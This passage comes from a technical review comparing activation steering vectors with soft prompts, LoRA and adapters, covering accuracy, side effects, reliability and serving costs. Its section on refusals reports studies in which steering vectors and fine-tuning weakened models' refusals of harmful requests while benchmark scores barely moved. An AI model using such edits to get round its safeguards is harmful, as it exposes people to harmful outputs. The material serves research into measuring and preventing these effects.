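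CLAS had an advantage over LoRA and ReFT because it took $d$ from labelled prompts that they never saw. The version of ReFT in this test has the same formula as CLAS, but it must also learn $d$ from the ten pairs. CLAS's lead therefore shows how useful the labels are when example answers are scarce, and is weaker evidence about the form of the edit.

The gap between CLAS and fixed vectors also has more than one possible cause, since CLAS can vary its strength across layers as well as inputs. When Hsu and colleagues replaced $d$ with a random direction, CLAS still averaged 72.4% over all 11 tasks on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 65.1% for fixed vectors with meaningful directions. On the three Llama models, this random version did worse than the fixed vectors. A random direction at a fixed strength averaged 32.0% on Qwen2.5-7B, so most of the random version's success there must come from learning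 when and how strongly to steer.

Another test required the model to return a document in three labelled fields: a negative version, a positive version and an exact copy. CLAS did this with a single sentiment direction per layer, changing the sign of the strength as the model moved from one field to the next. A fixed vector cannot do this task. Fixed vectors pushed the whole output one way, and strengths large enough to change the sentiment often broke the required format.

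### With and without a written instruction

Operators do not have to choose between steering a model and instructing it. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, measured what steering achieves alone and what it adds to an instruction. For output formats, such as JSON or all lowercase, they computed a difference-in-means vector from requests with and without the instruction, and scaled it to a vector $u$ of length 1. They then chose the strength separately at each token:

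$$h \leftarrow h + (\bar z - u^\top h)\,u$$

Here $\bar z$ is the average value of $u^\top h$ on requests that contain the instruction. This edit is LoReFT with $W = 0$. It sets every activation to the same level along $u$, so the experiment tests a fixed direction, but the amount added along it varies with the activation.

The researchers tested four chat models (Phi-3 Mini, Mistral 7B and two sizes of Gemma 2) on 163 requests. With no written instruction about format, the models met the required format by accident about 10% of the time, and steering raised this to about 30%. With a written instruction alone, they met it between 60% and 90% of the time. Adding steering to the instruction helped noticeably in two of the four models, though the improvement was statistically significant only in Phi-3. Heyman and Vandeputte also got their best results on formats by combining steering with an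 instruction.

Averaged steering vectors work poorly for some format instructions. For example, one instruction asked the model to end with a particular sentence, which differed between requests. An average over many such requests can encode that there should be a closing sentence, but not its specific wording.

Steering was better suited to controlling length. Stolfo and colleagues computed a vector from general requests for brevity and added it, scaled by a constant, to Phi-3's activations. As they raised the constant from 0 to 40, the model's outline for a film shrank from 324 words to 23. They then tested the vector on 200 requests whose instructions included explicit limits, from "at most 1 sentence" to "at most 5 sentences". Steering significantly improved compliance with all five limits.

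In a test with forbidden words, adding the vector for "do not use this word" made the word more likely, perhaps because the activations mainly reflected which word the instruction mentioned. Subtracting a vector for including the word worked much better. In one example, Phi-3 or Gemma 2 used "step" despite being told to avoid it, while the steered answer did not contain it.

### Trained vectors at the input

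None of these studies included a soft prompt. The closest comparison is by Radevski and colleagues, who train one input vector for each of 15 behaviours, such as answering in Spanish, using 10 to 50 words or writing in capitals. During training, the frozen model receives a request followed by the vector. Training adjusts the vector so that the model's next-token probabilities match those it gives when the written instruction replaces the vector. They train each vector on 50,000 requests.

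To combine behaviours, Radevski and colleagues also train a joining vector that goes between two behaviour vectors, like the word "and". They train it only on pairs drawn from 11 of the 15 behaviours, and a pair counts as unseen if it includes at least one of the other four. The table gives the share of Qwen3-8B's answers that met every requirement.

| Method | Seen pairs | Unseen pairs | Unseen triples |
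|---|---|---|---|
| Input vectors with joining vector | 90.9% | 76.9% | 59.5% |
| Input vectors side by side | 81.3% | 62.1% | 33.2% |
| Written instructions | 90.7% | 71.8% | 54.0% |
| Merged LoRAs | 81.5% | 44.8% | 17.6% |
| Summed difference-in-means vectors | 1.6% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

Steering did much worse in this comparison, but its vectors were differences in means, with no training, whereas the input vectors and the LoRAs were trained on the same 50,000 examples per behaviour with the same loss. Heyman and Vandeputte's results suggest that trained steering vectors would have done better, though probably not well, since even a trained constant vector rarely produced the required format in their tests.

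The choice of settings worsened the results. Radevski and colleagues added the vectors at layer 10 with a strength of 3, settings they had selected for one behaviour at a time. Adding two or three such vectors together generally changes the activations more than adding one. Even the few answers that met the requirements averaged only 1.1 out of 5 for quality, a sign that the steering had broken the model's text.

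The comparison with LoRA is fairer but still uneven, because only the input vectors had training in how to combine behaviours. The LoRAs were trained separately and merged afterwards. Placing the input vectors side by side, without the joining vector, removes that advantage. In that test, the input vectors did as well as the merged LoRAs on seen pairs and better on unseen ones, so they seem easier to combine.

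Steering's advantage over written instructions was largest on Qwen3-8B, at 5.1 points on unseen pairs of behaviours. It was 3.0 points on Qwen3-14B and 0.2 on Qwen3-4B, while instructions did slightly better on Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 4B. For single behaviours on Qwen3-8B, the two methods were nearly equal, at 92.0% and 91.7%. Combining them helped more consistently. On Llama 3 8B, it raised success on unseen pairs from 67.8% with instructions alone to 76.3%.

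### Soft prompts against trained steering vectors

No one seems to have compared soft prompts and steering vectors on a current chat model using the same training examples, the same loss and equally careful tuning of settings. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* gives two reasons for leaving prefix tuning out of its comparisons: edits to the output of attention tend to work less well than edits to the residual stream, and a prefix weakens the model's original attention output, which may harm its other abilities. It adds that earlier work on steering vectors also left out prefix tuning. These are reasonable predictions from the one-head formula, but a direct comparison is still needed to test them. The single input vectors of Radevski and colleagues performed as well as written instructions, which few steering vectors have done.

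The only direct test comes from Subramani and colleagues, who repeated their sentence-reproduction experiment on GPT-2 with the trained vectors placed among the input embeddings. One input vector scored 81.7 on BLEU, five scored 94.3 and ten scored 98.7, with no further gain from using up to fifty. A single vector added in the middle layers did slightly better, scoring up to 100 in their main experiments. A vector inside the model therefore stores a sentence more efficiently per trained parameter, although the difference in score is tiny once there are ten input vectors. The test also covered only the recall of single memorised sentences in a model of 117 million weights, which is a very different task from making a chat model formal on any subject.

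A fair test would also have to train the soft prompt well, which is difficult. In *Residual Prompt Tuning*, Razdaibiedina, Mao and colleagues (2023) describe ordinary prompt tuning as typically worse than other efficient methods and quite sensitive to its settings. They passed each trained prompt vector through a small network and added the result to the original vector. On SuperGLUE with T5-Base, this scored 7 points higher than ordinary prompt tuning. The trained steering vector's score on AxBench rose from 0.026 to 0.65 with the same loss, which shows how misleading a comparison can be when one method is badly tuned.

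## Where added vectors fail, and what else they change

A very large steering strength ruins the generated text because it pushes activations outside the range that ordinary text produces, and training fitted the model's later layers to that range.

It also makes the activations of different tokens more alike. Suppose two tokens have activations that are perpendicular to each other and to $v$, and all three vectors have the same length. After steering, the cosine similarity between the two activations is

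$$\frac{\alpha^2}{1+\alpha^2}$$

This is 0 without steering, 0.5 at a strength of 1, and 0.96 at a strength of 5. The later layers then receive little information that distinguishes the tokens, which may be why strongly steered text tends to repeat itself.

Xu and colleagues measured separately how much steering strengthened the behaviour and how much it reduced quality. For each question they took two answers, one that shows the concept and one that shows its opposite. The ratio of the answers' probabilities gives the model's preference, and their sum gives what the paper calls utility. Suppose both answers start with a probability of 0.02. If steering raises one to 0.03 and lowers the other to 0.001, the ratio rises from 1 to 30, but the sum falls from 0.040 to 0.031.

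Utility was highest near a strength of zero and fell in both directions. LoRA and a full change to one weight matrix showed the same pattern when the researchers scaled them up. But a LoRA normally runs at its training strength, whereas operators usually have to find a steering vector's strength by trial. The sum is an imperfect measure of quality, because it falls whenever the model prefers a third answer, even a good one.

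A soft prompt has no strength setting like $\alpha$. It competes with the request for attention and can crowd the request out, but it can't push the output further and further in one direction, as increasing $\alpha$ can.

### Loss of quality in summaries

Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, measured the damage on a practical task, summarising chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers. They steered 13 models with difference-in-means vectors for topic, sentiment, toxicity or simple language. The table shows the results of steering towards simple language (positive strengths) or complex language (negative strengths). GPT-5 mini gave the scores, from 0 to 1.

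| Strength | Simplicity | Fluency | Faithfulness to the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| −1 | 0.17 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.37 |

The summaries stopped getting simpler at a strength of 0.5, so increasing it further only made them worse. Making the language complex required a strength of about −1, which reduced quality only slightly.

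As the steering strength rose, the models first invented facts that suited the target and then began to repeat words associated with it. For example, when an article described criticism of Finnair over its flights in Ukrainian airspace, a small Llama model steered toward positive sentiment at a strength of 1.5 wrote that the airline "was praised for its efforts to reassure passengers". Steering for sentiment caused more of these inventions than steering for simple language. The larger models degraded less at high strengths.

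Written instructions hardly affected quality, but they gave weaker control than steering in small models and about equal control in larger ones. Combining the two gave the best balance of control and quality. On Gemma 3 12B, steering at a strength of 0.5 with an instruction changed sentiment about as much as steering at 1.5 without one. Braun and colleagues also tried skipping the vector at any token whose activation already lay further along the steering direction than the average positive example. This reduced the damage but weakened the intended effect.

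Another remedy is to rotate the activation towards the target direction instead of adding to it. Adding $(5, 0)$ to $(3, 4)$ gives $(8, 4)$, which increases the length from 5 to 8.9. Rotating $(3, 4)$ to $(4, 3)$ or $(5, 0)$ keeps the length at 5. *Angular Steering* (2025) tested rotations through a full circle and found that benchmark accuracy mostly held up. The exception was a 3-billion-weight Qwen model, which did worse between 160° and 280°.

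### Which tokens receive the vector

How strongly an operator can steer a model before corrupting its answers depends heavily on which tokens they steer. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added difference-in-means vectors to two chat models and looked for the lowest strength at which most answers became corrupted.

| Tokens steered | Gemma 2B | Llama 2 7B |
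|---|---|---|
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| Last prompt token only | 50 | 80 |
| All output tokens | 50 | 80 |
| All prompt and output tokens | 3 | 3 |

These are upper limits, not recommended settings, and they apply only to these vectors, because a longer vector needs a smaller $\alpha$. Steering every output token allowed as much strength as steering a single prompt token, so the number of steered tokens cannot be the whole explanation. A more likely explanation is that steering the whole prompt distorts the request's keys and values, which stay intact for the output tokens to attend to when only those tokens are steered. However, the answers were at most 32 tokens long, and damage might build up over a longer text.

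*Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) gives another example of the effect of position. When the researchers steered all tokens during MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the rival methods at their best settings produced fragments of web addresses. In the main comparison, they steered only the last prompt token, as their own method does.

How well trained vectors work also depends on which tokens they are added to. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* trained vectors to make models bring up AxBench concepts and tested them at different token positions. On Qwen2.5 32B, steering the whole prompt gave the highest concept score, 1.58 out of 2, but an overall score of 0.88, because the answers neglected the request or lost fluency. Steering only the first two and last two prompt tokens gave 1.33 for the concept and 1.16 overall. Steering every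 token, including the output, gave 1.27 and 0.93.

The paper therefore proposes prompt-only steering vectors, which are trained to be added to a few prompt tokens. The model then writes its answer without further steering, as in Prefix Steering, but the vector comes from gradient descent instead of a difference in means. Training also sets the vector's strength, so the operator does not have to search for it.

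Training $\alpha$ and $v$ together is delicate because the model sees only their product. In one training step, the product changes by

$$\Delta(\alpha v) = (\Delta\alpha)\,v + \alpha\,(\Delta v) + (\Delta\alpha)(\Delta v)$$

The researchers worked out how large each step should be to keep all three terms at a useful size as the model's width $n$ grows. They found that the two step sizes should vary inversely, so a larger step for $\alpha$ requires a smaller one for $v$. In their scheme, the entries of $v$ start at around $1/\sqrt{n}$ and $\alpha$ starts at a multiple of $\sqrt{n}$. For a width of 4,096, the entries start at about 1/64 and the strength $\alpha$ at 64 times a constant, which the developer chooses once for each layer. Results still depended strongly on this constant and on the step size for $\alpha$, so trained vectors, unlike computed ones, can fail because of poor training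 settings.

With the language-modelling loss, the prompt-only vectors scored 0.76 on AxBench with Gemma 2 2B, 0.86 with Gemma 2 9B and 1.05 with Qwen2.5 32B. Vectors trained the same way but added to every token scored 0.74, 0.82 and 0.92. With a preference loss, the prompt-only score on Qwen rose to 1.10, slightly above the 1.06 for text prompting.

The difference in side effects was much larger. The next table gives accuracy on short versions of MMLU and GSM8K while the model was being steered towards an unrelated concept, averaged over 50 concepts.

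| Method | Gemma 2 2B: MMLU / GSM8K | Gemma 2 9B: MMLU / GSM8K | Qwen2.5 32B: MMLU / GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 54.0 / 79.0 | 74.0 / 93.0 | 74.0 / 97.0 |
| Text prompting | 53.7 / 61.0 | 62.1 / 88.6 | 63.8 / 93.4 |
| Trained vector, every token | 41.5 / 10.7 | 54.2 / 8.6 | 41.1 / 6.6 |
| Trained vector, four prompt tokens | 52.9 / 50.5 | 55.4 / 68.4 | 58.4 / 78.2 |

Across both losses, steering every token lowered GSM8K accuracy by 68 to 90 points, and steering only the prompt lowered it by 18 to 29. Some of the drop is inherent in the task, since a model that must mention the Golden Gate Bridge while solving a math problem is likely to do worse at the problem. Text prompting also lowered accuracy, but by less.

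On the Gemma models, the prompt-only vectors kept more ability partly because they steered less. The mathematics prompts were about 1,000 tokens long, and altering four tokens had less influence over them. On these prompts, the prompt-only vector had a steering score of 0.36 for the 2-billion-weight model, compared with 0.66 for the vector added at every token. On Qwen, however, the prompt-only vector kept more ability and also steered more strongly, with a score of 1.04 compared with 0.75.

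The researchers also tested user requests that told the model to avoid the concept. Vectors added at every token and trained with the preference loss resisted these instructions best. Cutting the strength of such vectors to 80% or 50% gave a worse balance between resistance and accuracy than prompt-only steering did.

### Vectors that work on average

A vector can also fail at strengths that leave the text fluent. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested CAA on 40 multiple-choice datasets, using Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. For each question, they subtracted the logit of the other answer from the logit of the answer that matched the behaviour, and measured the slope of this difference as steering strength increased. In several datasets, nearly half the questions had negative slopes, meaning the vector pushed the model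 away from the matching answer. An average can hide these failures, since slopes of 2, 2 and −1 average to 1 and the vector appears to work.

Part of the variation came from the answer format. In some datasets the vector worked better when the matching answer was A, and in others when it was B, even though the two letters were equally common in the training pairs.

Tan and colleagues also computed vectors under one prompt and used them under another, such as a system prompt that discouraged the behaviour. The vectors often still worked, though less well on average. They transferred best when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is inconvenient because operators mostly want to steer a model toward behaviour it does not already show.

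Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues repeated the test on Llama 2 7B with 36 of these behaviours in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025). The vector moved the model the wrong way on about a third of all questions, with a range of 3% to 50% across datasets. They tried seven ways of writing the training prompts, with and without instructions or worked examples. The vectors often pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, but none was clearly more reliable than the rest.

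What did predict success were the two properties described earlier, directional agreement and the separation of positive from negative activations. A standard measure of this separation along the steering direction is

$$d' = \frac{\mu_+ - \mu_-}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the two average positions along that direction and $\sigma$ is the spread around them. If the averages are 1 and −1, a spread of 0.5 gives $d' = 4$ and the two groups barely overlap. A spread of 2 gives $d' = 1$, and they overlap heavily. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis from the same project, concludes that steering is unreliable where no single direction represents the behaviour well.

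Gao and colleagues doubt that separation is a dependable guide and offer a geometric explanation of why the same vector suits some requests and not others. A model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the concepts' directions must overlap. For a given request, they write the ideal change in the activation as a sum over these directions:

$$v_d = \sum_i \alpha^{(i)} a^{(i)}$$

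Here $a^{(i)}$ is the direction of concept $i$ and $\alpha^{(i)}$ is how much of it the change contains. Suppose the ideal change for one request is $(2, 0)$, the sum of $(1, 1)$ for formality and $(1, -1)$ for brevity. A steering vector estimated from other requests will be slightly off, perhaps $(2, 0.5)$ or $(2, -0.5)$. These are equally close to the ideal, but the first adds more formality than brevity and the second does the reverse.

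They picture the ideal change as the axis of a cylinder. The estimated vector leans away from this axis into a sector that either helps or hinders the concept. They prove that $v_d$ and the steering vector do not determine whether the sector helps or hinders, because different mixtures of concepts can add up to the same $v_d$.

They tested this on 100 concepts. Shrinking the part of the vector perpendicular to the axis allowed stronger steering before the text degraded, but the concept also took more strength to appear. Requests with similar ideal changes did not respond to steering in similar ways (the correlation was −0.03). The evidence is consistent with the hypothesis but does not establish it, because nobody can observe the underlying concept directions, and errors in estimating a vector could disrupt text for other reasons. Shrinking the perpendicular part is also not a ready remedy,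 because finding the axis requires the activations that the model would have with the concept present.

These reliability measurements all used computed vectors. Training should help, since the loss falls when a vector works on more of the examples, but the same vector is still added for every input. Braun and colleagues expect BiPO's trained vectors to show the same pattern, but did not test them. The edits described earlier that vary in strength between tokens address the problem more directly.

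Reliability also depends on the behaviour being steered. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* found that traits affecting the overall structure and style of a text, such as formality, were the easiest to steer, and unconventional or local ones the hardest. Combining several vectors weakened the traits and made the text less coherent, whichever method the researchers used.

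Ostermann and colleagues rate steering vectors, soft prompts, adapters and LoRA as equally reliable. This is generous to steering, given how many inputs it moves the wrong way, but nobody seems to have made a comparable count for the other methods. The known weaknesses of those methods are more in training. As earlier results showed, soft prompts and adapters can be sensitive to their starting values, and LoRA's accuracy can vary between runs. All three can overfit a small dataset, though soft prompts often transferred to unfamiliar material better than full fine-tuning did.

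### Changes in other behaviours

Even a vector that works reliably may have unintended effects on other behaviours. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three models. Side effects were widespread and often asymmetric. For example, steering for one behaviour could increase a second, while steering for the second reduced the first.

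The similarity between two steering vectors explained at most 23% of these effects. It could not have explained the asymmetry, because cosine similarity is symmetric. The angle between a formality vector and an honesty vector, for example, is therefore a poor test of whether one will disturb the other. The paper proposes a method for predicting the side effects before steering, including whether each behaviour will increase or decrease.

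In the summarisation study, steering Qwen 3 32B towards toxicity made its summaries more negative, but steering it towards negative sentiment did not make them more toxic. Otherwise, steering towards one of the four target properties hardly affected the others until the text broke down. The study may have found fewer side effects because it examined far fewer behaviours.

Effects on general ability vary just as much. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested a method called StTP on Llama 3.3 70B. Steering for compassion largely preserved the model's abilities, while steering for honesty lowered its MMLU score by 16 points. StTP steers only activations that fall on the wrong side of a decision boundary, but for honesty in this model, even neutral tokens fell on that side, so they were steered unnecessarily.

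Full fine-tuning can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task overwrites older abilities. Soft prompts, adapters and LoRA avoid this because they keep the original weights frozen, but they can still do harm while in use. Ostermann and colleagues rate steering as more specific than any of the three, meaning it disturbs unrelated abilities less. This depends a great deal on how the operator applies the vector, as shown by the losses on GSM8K from steering every token.

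### Effects on refusals

Steering can weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that vectors for other behaviours made models more likely to give in to attempts to get around their refusals. Accuracy on MMLU and on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, typically changed by less than 5 points, so the models had not broken down in general, and an operator who checked only those two scores would have missed the problem.

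Steering a model towards refusal makes it reject many harmless requests too. *FineSteer* (2026) addresses this by measuring how strongly a request is associated with the behaviour to be steered, and steering only when the measure passes a learned threshold. Safety training can also make a model resist steering. In the summarisation study, steering for toxicity had little effect below a strength of about 2, and at that strength the text began to break down into repeated words.

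Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) found this in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, which examines a different use of steering vectors called preventative steering. The technique comes from *Persona Vectors*, in which Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) computed directions for traits such as sycophancy and hallucination. A developer can subtract such a vector while the model answers. In preventative steering, the developer instead adds the vector during fine-tuning, to keep the model from learning the trait, and removes it afterwards.

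Adding the unwanted trait's vector during training leaves the weights with less of the trait to learn. Suppose fitting the training examples requires a shift of 3 along the trait's direction. If the vector supplies 2, the weights need to learn only the remaining 1, and only that 1 remains after the vector is removed. According to Tang and colleagues, Chen and Arditi recommended the method because it preserves accuracy on MMLU, but did not check its effect on refusals.

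The audit fine-tuned three chat models on examples that showed either sycophancy or hallucination. Without steering, the trait then appeared in 89% to 100% of answers. The table shows how often it appeared with preventative steering at a strength of 3, and how often the models complied with harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark.

| Model and training data | Trait after steering | Harmful requests: without steering | Harmful requests: with steering |
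|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, sycophancy | 27.9% | 8.2% | 11.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, hallucination | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, sycophancy | 59.8% | 20% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, hallucination | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, sycophancy | 76.4% | 48% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, hallucination | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

Models fine-tuned on the hallucination data complied far more often than those fine-tuned on the sycophancy data, so the hallucination data alone probably weakened refusals considerably. Preventative steering undid most of that damage, even though it removed a much smaller share of the hallucination. With the sycophancy data, steering had little effect on refusals, and the three safety benchmarks gave conflicting results for each model. MMLU accuracy varied by at most 2.1 points within each series of steering strengths, so it again did not reflect the change in refusals.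 Each result comes from a single training run, which makes the small differences hard to interpret.

Subtracting the vectors while the original models answered kept both traits below 6% and usually left the text coherent. The exception was hallucination in Llama, where the coherence score fell to 40%. These results can't be compared fairly with those of preventative steering, because the original models showed the traits in only 4% to 34% of answers before subtraction.

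Soft prompts, adapters and LoRA could presumably learn to comply from the same data. Freezing the original weights doesn't prevent this, but it ensures that the old refusals return when the developer removes the added parameters. Preventative steering might protect these methods too, since it acts on the activations during training, whichever parameters are being trained. Its best strength may be higher than the audit's maximum of 3. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), which compared preventative steering with other ways of keeping unwanted traits out of fine-tuning, tried strengths of 1 and 5 and found that 5 worked better.

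## What each method costs to train, store and run

A steering vector for Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers, while bottleneck adapters throughout the same model can have nearly 34 million. The table shows the arithmetic. The model has 32 layers, activations of width 4,096, and keys and values of width 1,024. The storage sizes assume two bytes per number.

| Method | Arithmetic | Numbers | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
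| One steering vector | 4,096 | 4,096 | 8 kB |
| Soft prompt, 20 vectors | 20 × 4,096 | 81,920 | 164 kB |
| One steering vector per layer | 32 × 4,096 | 131,072 | 262 kB |
| Prefix, 20 positions | 20 × 32 × 2 × 1,024 | 1,310,720 | 2.6 MB |
| LoRA, rank 8, queries and values | 32 × 8 × (8,192 + 5,120) | 3,407,872 | 6.8 MB |
| Two adapters per layer, width 64 | 64 × (2 × 64 × 4,096 + 64 + 4,096) | 33,820,672 | 68 MB |
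| Full fine-tuning | all weights | about 8 billion | 16 GB |

In the LoRA row, at rank 8, each input and output of a matrix adds 8 numbers. The query matrix has 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, or 8,192 in total, and the value matrix has 4,096 inputs and 1,024 outputs, or 5,120 in total. Each adapter has two matrices of 64 × 4,096 numbers and two biases, one of 64 numbers and one of 4,096.

These totals depend heavily on the settings. The rank-8 LoRA that Adila and colleagues trained on this model had about 21 million parameters, or 0.26% as many as the model itself. A rank-8 LoRA reaches that size on this model when it changes all seven weight matrices in every layer. Two LoRAs described as "rank-8" can differ sixfold in size, depending on which matrices they change.

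Most of the storage saving comes from sharing one copy of the model across tasks. Hu and colleagues calculated that 100 fully fine-tuned copies of GPT-3 would take 35 terabytes, while one copy with 100 small LoRAs would take 354 gigabytes, only slightly more than the model alone. Replacing those LoRAs with steering vectors would save at most another 4 gigabytes.

### Why fewer parameters save little training time

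For a model with $N$ weights, computing the output takes about $2N$ operations per token, because each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Training then works backwards through the layers. It needs about $2N$ operations to carry the gradient from each layer to the one before, and another $2N$ to compute the gradient of the weights themselves. Freezing the model removes only this last part:

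$$\underbrace{2N + 2N + 2N}_{\text{full fine-tuning}} = 6N, \qquad \underbrace{2N + 2N}_{\text{soft prompt}} = 4N, \qquad \underbrace{2N + \tfrac{19}{32}\,2N}_{\text{vector after layer 13}} \approx 3.2N$$

The soft prompt in the table has about 100,000 times fewer numbers than the model, but training it takes only a third less computation per token than training the whole model. LoRA also takes about $4N$ operations per token if it changes the first layer. A steering vector after layer 13 takes less because the gradient passes back through only 19 of the 32 layers. This saving comes from the vector's position, since a vector added after the first layer would have just as few numbers but take almost as much computation to train as a soft prompt.

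Hu and colleagues' measurements fit this estimate. Their LoRA for GPT-3 trained roughly 10,000 times fewer parameters than full fine-tuning, and each GPU processed 43.1 tokens per second instead of 32.5, which cut the time per token by a quarter.

Freezing the model saves more memory than time. Training with Adam, a widely used form of gradient descent, requires storing a gradient and two running averages for every number trained. For full fine-tuning of the Llama model, the weights, gradients and averages take at least 64 gigabytes at two bytes per number. With the model frozen, the weights still take 16 gigabytes, but the gradients and averages take almost no memory. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues reduced memory use from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, about the size of the weights. Training also requires storing activations for the backward pass, and these take more memory as the texts get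 longer, however few numbers the developer trains.

### Computing a vector and finding its settings

Computing a difference-in-means vector needs no backward pass, so any machine that can run the model can do it. If the library's operator has 500 pairs of formal and informal replies, and each reply is 100 tokens long, the model processes 100,000 tokens. One run over them gives a vector for every layer.

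The operator then has to choose a layer and a strength. Trying five layers and six strengths on 20 requests produces 600 answers, or 120,000 tokens at 200 tokens per answer. This search takes more computation than computing the vector did, and a person or another model has to judge the answers. Together, computing the vector and running the search take about $2N$ operations for each of 220,000 tokens. Training a soft prompt with three passes through 1,000 examples of 150 tokens would take $4N$ operations for each of 450,000 tokens, about four times as much.

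Turner, Thiergart and colleagues report in *Activation Addition* (2023), an earlier version of their steering paper, that a layer and strength that worked for one vector often worked for others in the same model, provided the concepts were similarly abstract. They found most of their example prompt pairs within minutes. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026), however, describes steering as highly sensitive to strength and notes that using the same strength for all inputs often gives poor results. It proposes predicting whether a strength will succeed before the model has written the full answer, so that the search can drop bad settings early.

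Trained methods also need a hyperparameter search, in which each trial is a complete training run. In *Activated LoRA*, Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues (2025) tried every pairing of four ranks and five learning rates on each task and model to compare two kinds of LoRA fairly. With seven tasks, four models and two methods, this came to 1,120 runs.

### How much data each method needs

Activation Addition needs only two prompts. Contrastive methods that average over many pairs need more, but Ostermann and colleagues, citing Tan and colleagues, report little improvement beyond 80 to 100 pairs per property. Ostermann and colleagues also judge that standard LoRA needs about as much data as full fine-tuning and that bottleneck adapters perform poorly when data are scarce. The evidence on trained input vectors is mixed. Prefix tuning did well with a few hundred examples, but other studies found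 that prompt tuning needed many more.

Sparse autoencoders need by far the most training data, commonly 8 billion activations or more. Most operators never train their own, because researchers have published autoencoders for the Gemma and Llama models. They only have to find a suitable feature in one of these.

In the test by Hsu and colleagues, LoRA trained on ten pairs did better on average than fixed vectors whose directions came from up to 200 labelled prompts, so a method that works with few examples may not make the best use of them. Computed vectors have a clearer advantage when the operator has examples of a property but no model answers to train on.

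### Delays while the model runs

Adding a vector at one layer takes 4,096 additions per token, compared with roughly 16 billion operations for the rest of the Llama model. Turner and colleagues measured the delay in models with 124 million to 2.7 billion weights. As model size increased, the percentage delay stayed roughly flat in the OPT family and fell in the GPT family. Their timing included running the two contrasting prompts through the model, so a stored vector would add less delay. Writing the vector into a bias, where the model's design allows it, removes the separate step.

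Bottleneck adapters add little arithmetic, but the model has to run them in sequence with its own sublayers, which can cause a noticeable delay. Hu and colleagues measured this on GPT-2 Medium in 2021. The original adapter design by Houlsby and colleagues increased the time for a batch of 32 texts of 512 tokens each from 1,449 to 1,492 milliseconds, or 3%. For a single text of 128 tokens, the time rose from 19.8 to 25.8 milliseconds, or about 30%, though the single-text timings varied by more than 2 milliseconds between trials. The relative delay was larger for the single text because much of the GPU's capacity was idle during the extra steps, whereas the batch kept it busy. Splitting a model across several GPUs increases the delay, because they have to exchange results more often. A LoRA merged into the model's weights causes no such delay.

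A soft prompt adds tokens to the input instead of steps to the computation. Its 20 vectors take 164 kilobytes on disk. In the key-value cache they take 2.6 megabytes, the same as a 20-position prefix, because the model computes keys and values for them in every layer. That is only 0.25% of the cache for an 8,000-token conversation. Hu and colleagues objected in 2021 that such methods use up part of the limited input length, but this matters less for Llama 3.1, which has room for 128,000 tokens. Written instructions also take up context, and a short one like "Answer in a formal register" takes fewer than 20 tokens, so a soft prompt saves space only if it replaces long instructions or a set of examples.

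### Serving many variants at once

A company that runs assistants for 100 libraries would like to process their requests together, because a GPU handles a large batch much more efficiently than single requests. Merged LoRAs make this difficult because each merged copy of the model has different weights, so requests for different libraries can't share a matrix multiplication.

The alternative is to leave the LoRAs unmerged. For request $k$, the software computes

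$$W_0x_k + B_kA_kx_k$$

The large multiplication by $W_0$ covers the whole batch, and only the small second term differs between requests. Computing that term separately brings back some of the delay that merging removes. Steering vectors are simpler to mix, since the software only has to add $\alpha_k v_k$ to the activations of request $k$. An operator who writes a vector into the model's biases can no longer vary it between requests, just as with a merged LoRA. Soft prompts are also easy to mix, because each request includes its own extra vectors and the model processes them all in the same way.

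Serving software has supported LoRA for longer than steering. The widely used open-source program vLLM has built-in support for running many LoRAs, and extensions now add steering. *EasySteer* (2025) handles difference-in-means vectors, sparse autoencoder features and trained edits such as LoReFT. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) lets the operator set the vector, layers and strength for each request, so one library's assistant could be more formal than another's.

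Large models are harder to steer because servers often split each weight matrix across several GPUs. According to *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026), two open-source steering libraries, llm-steer and steering-vectors, do not yet handle this setup. Ostermann and colleagues write that steering still relies on custom code and manual tuning, and they call for shared collections of vectors and tested methods for choosing layers.

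### Switching methods during a conversation

Suppose a library's assistant has answered a long question, and the operator wants a LoRA trained for fact-checking to compare the answer with the library's documents. The cached keys and values come from the original weights, so the LoRA cannot use them. The model has to process the whole conversation again before the check can begin.

Greenewald and colleagues' method, Activated LoRA, avoids this by applying the weight change only from a chosen token $t$ onwards. The keys, for example, become

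$$k_j = \begin{cases} W_K x_j & j < t \\ (W_K + \Delta W_K)\,x_j & j \ge t \end{cases}$$

and queries and values follow the same rule. Because a token's activation never depends on later tokens, everything before $t$ is identical in the two models, and the fact-checker can read the existing cache. A short sequence of tokens marks the point where the change begins.

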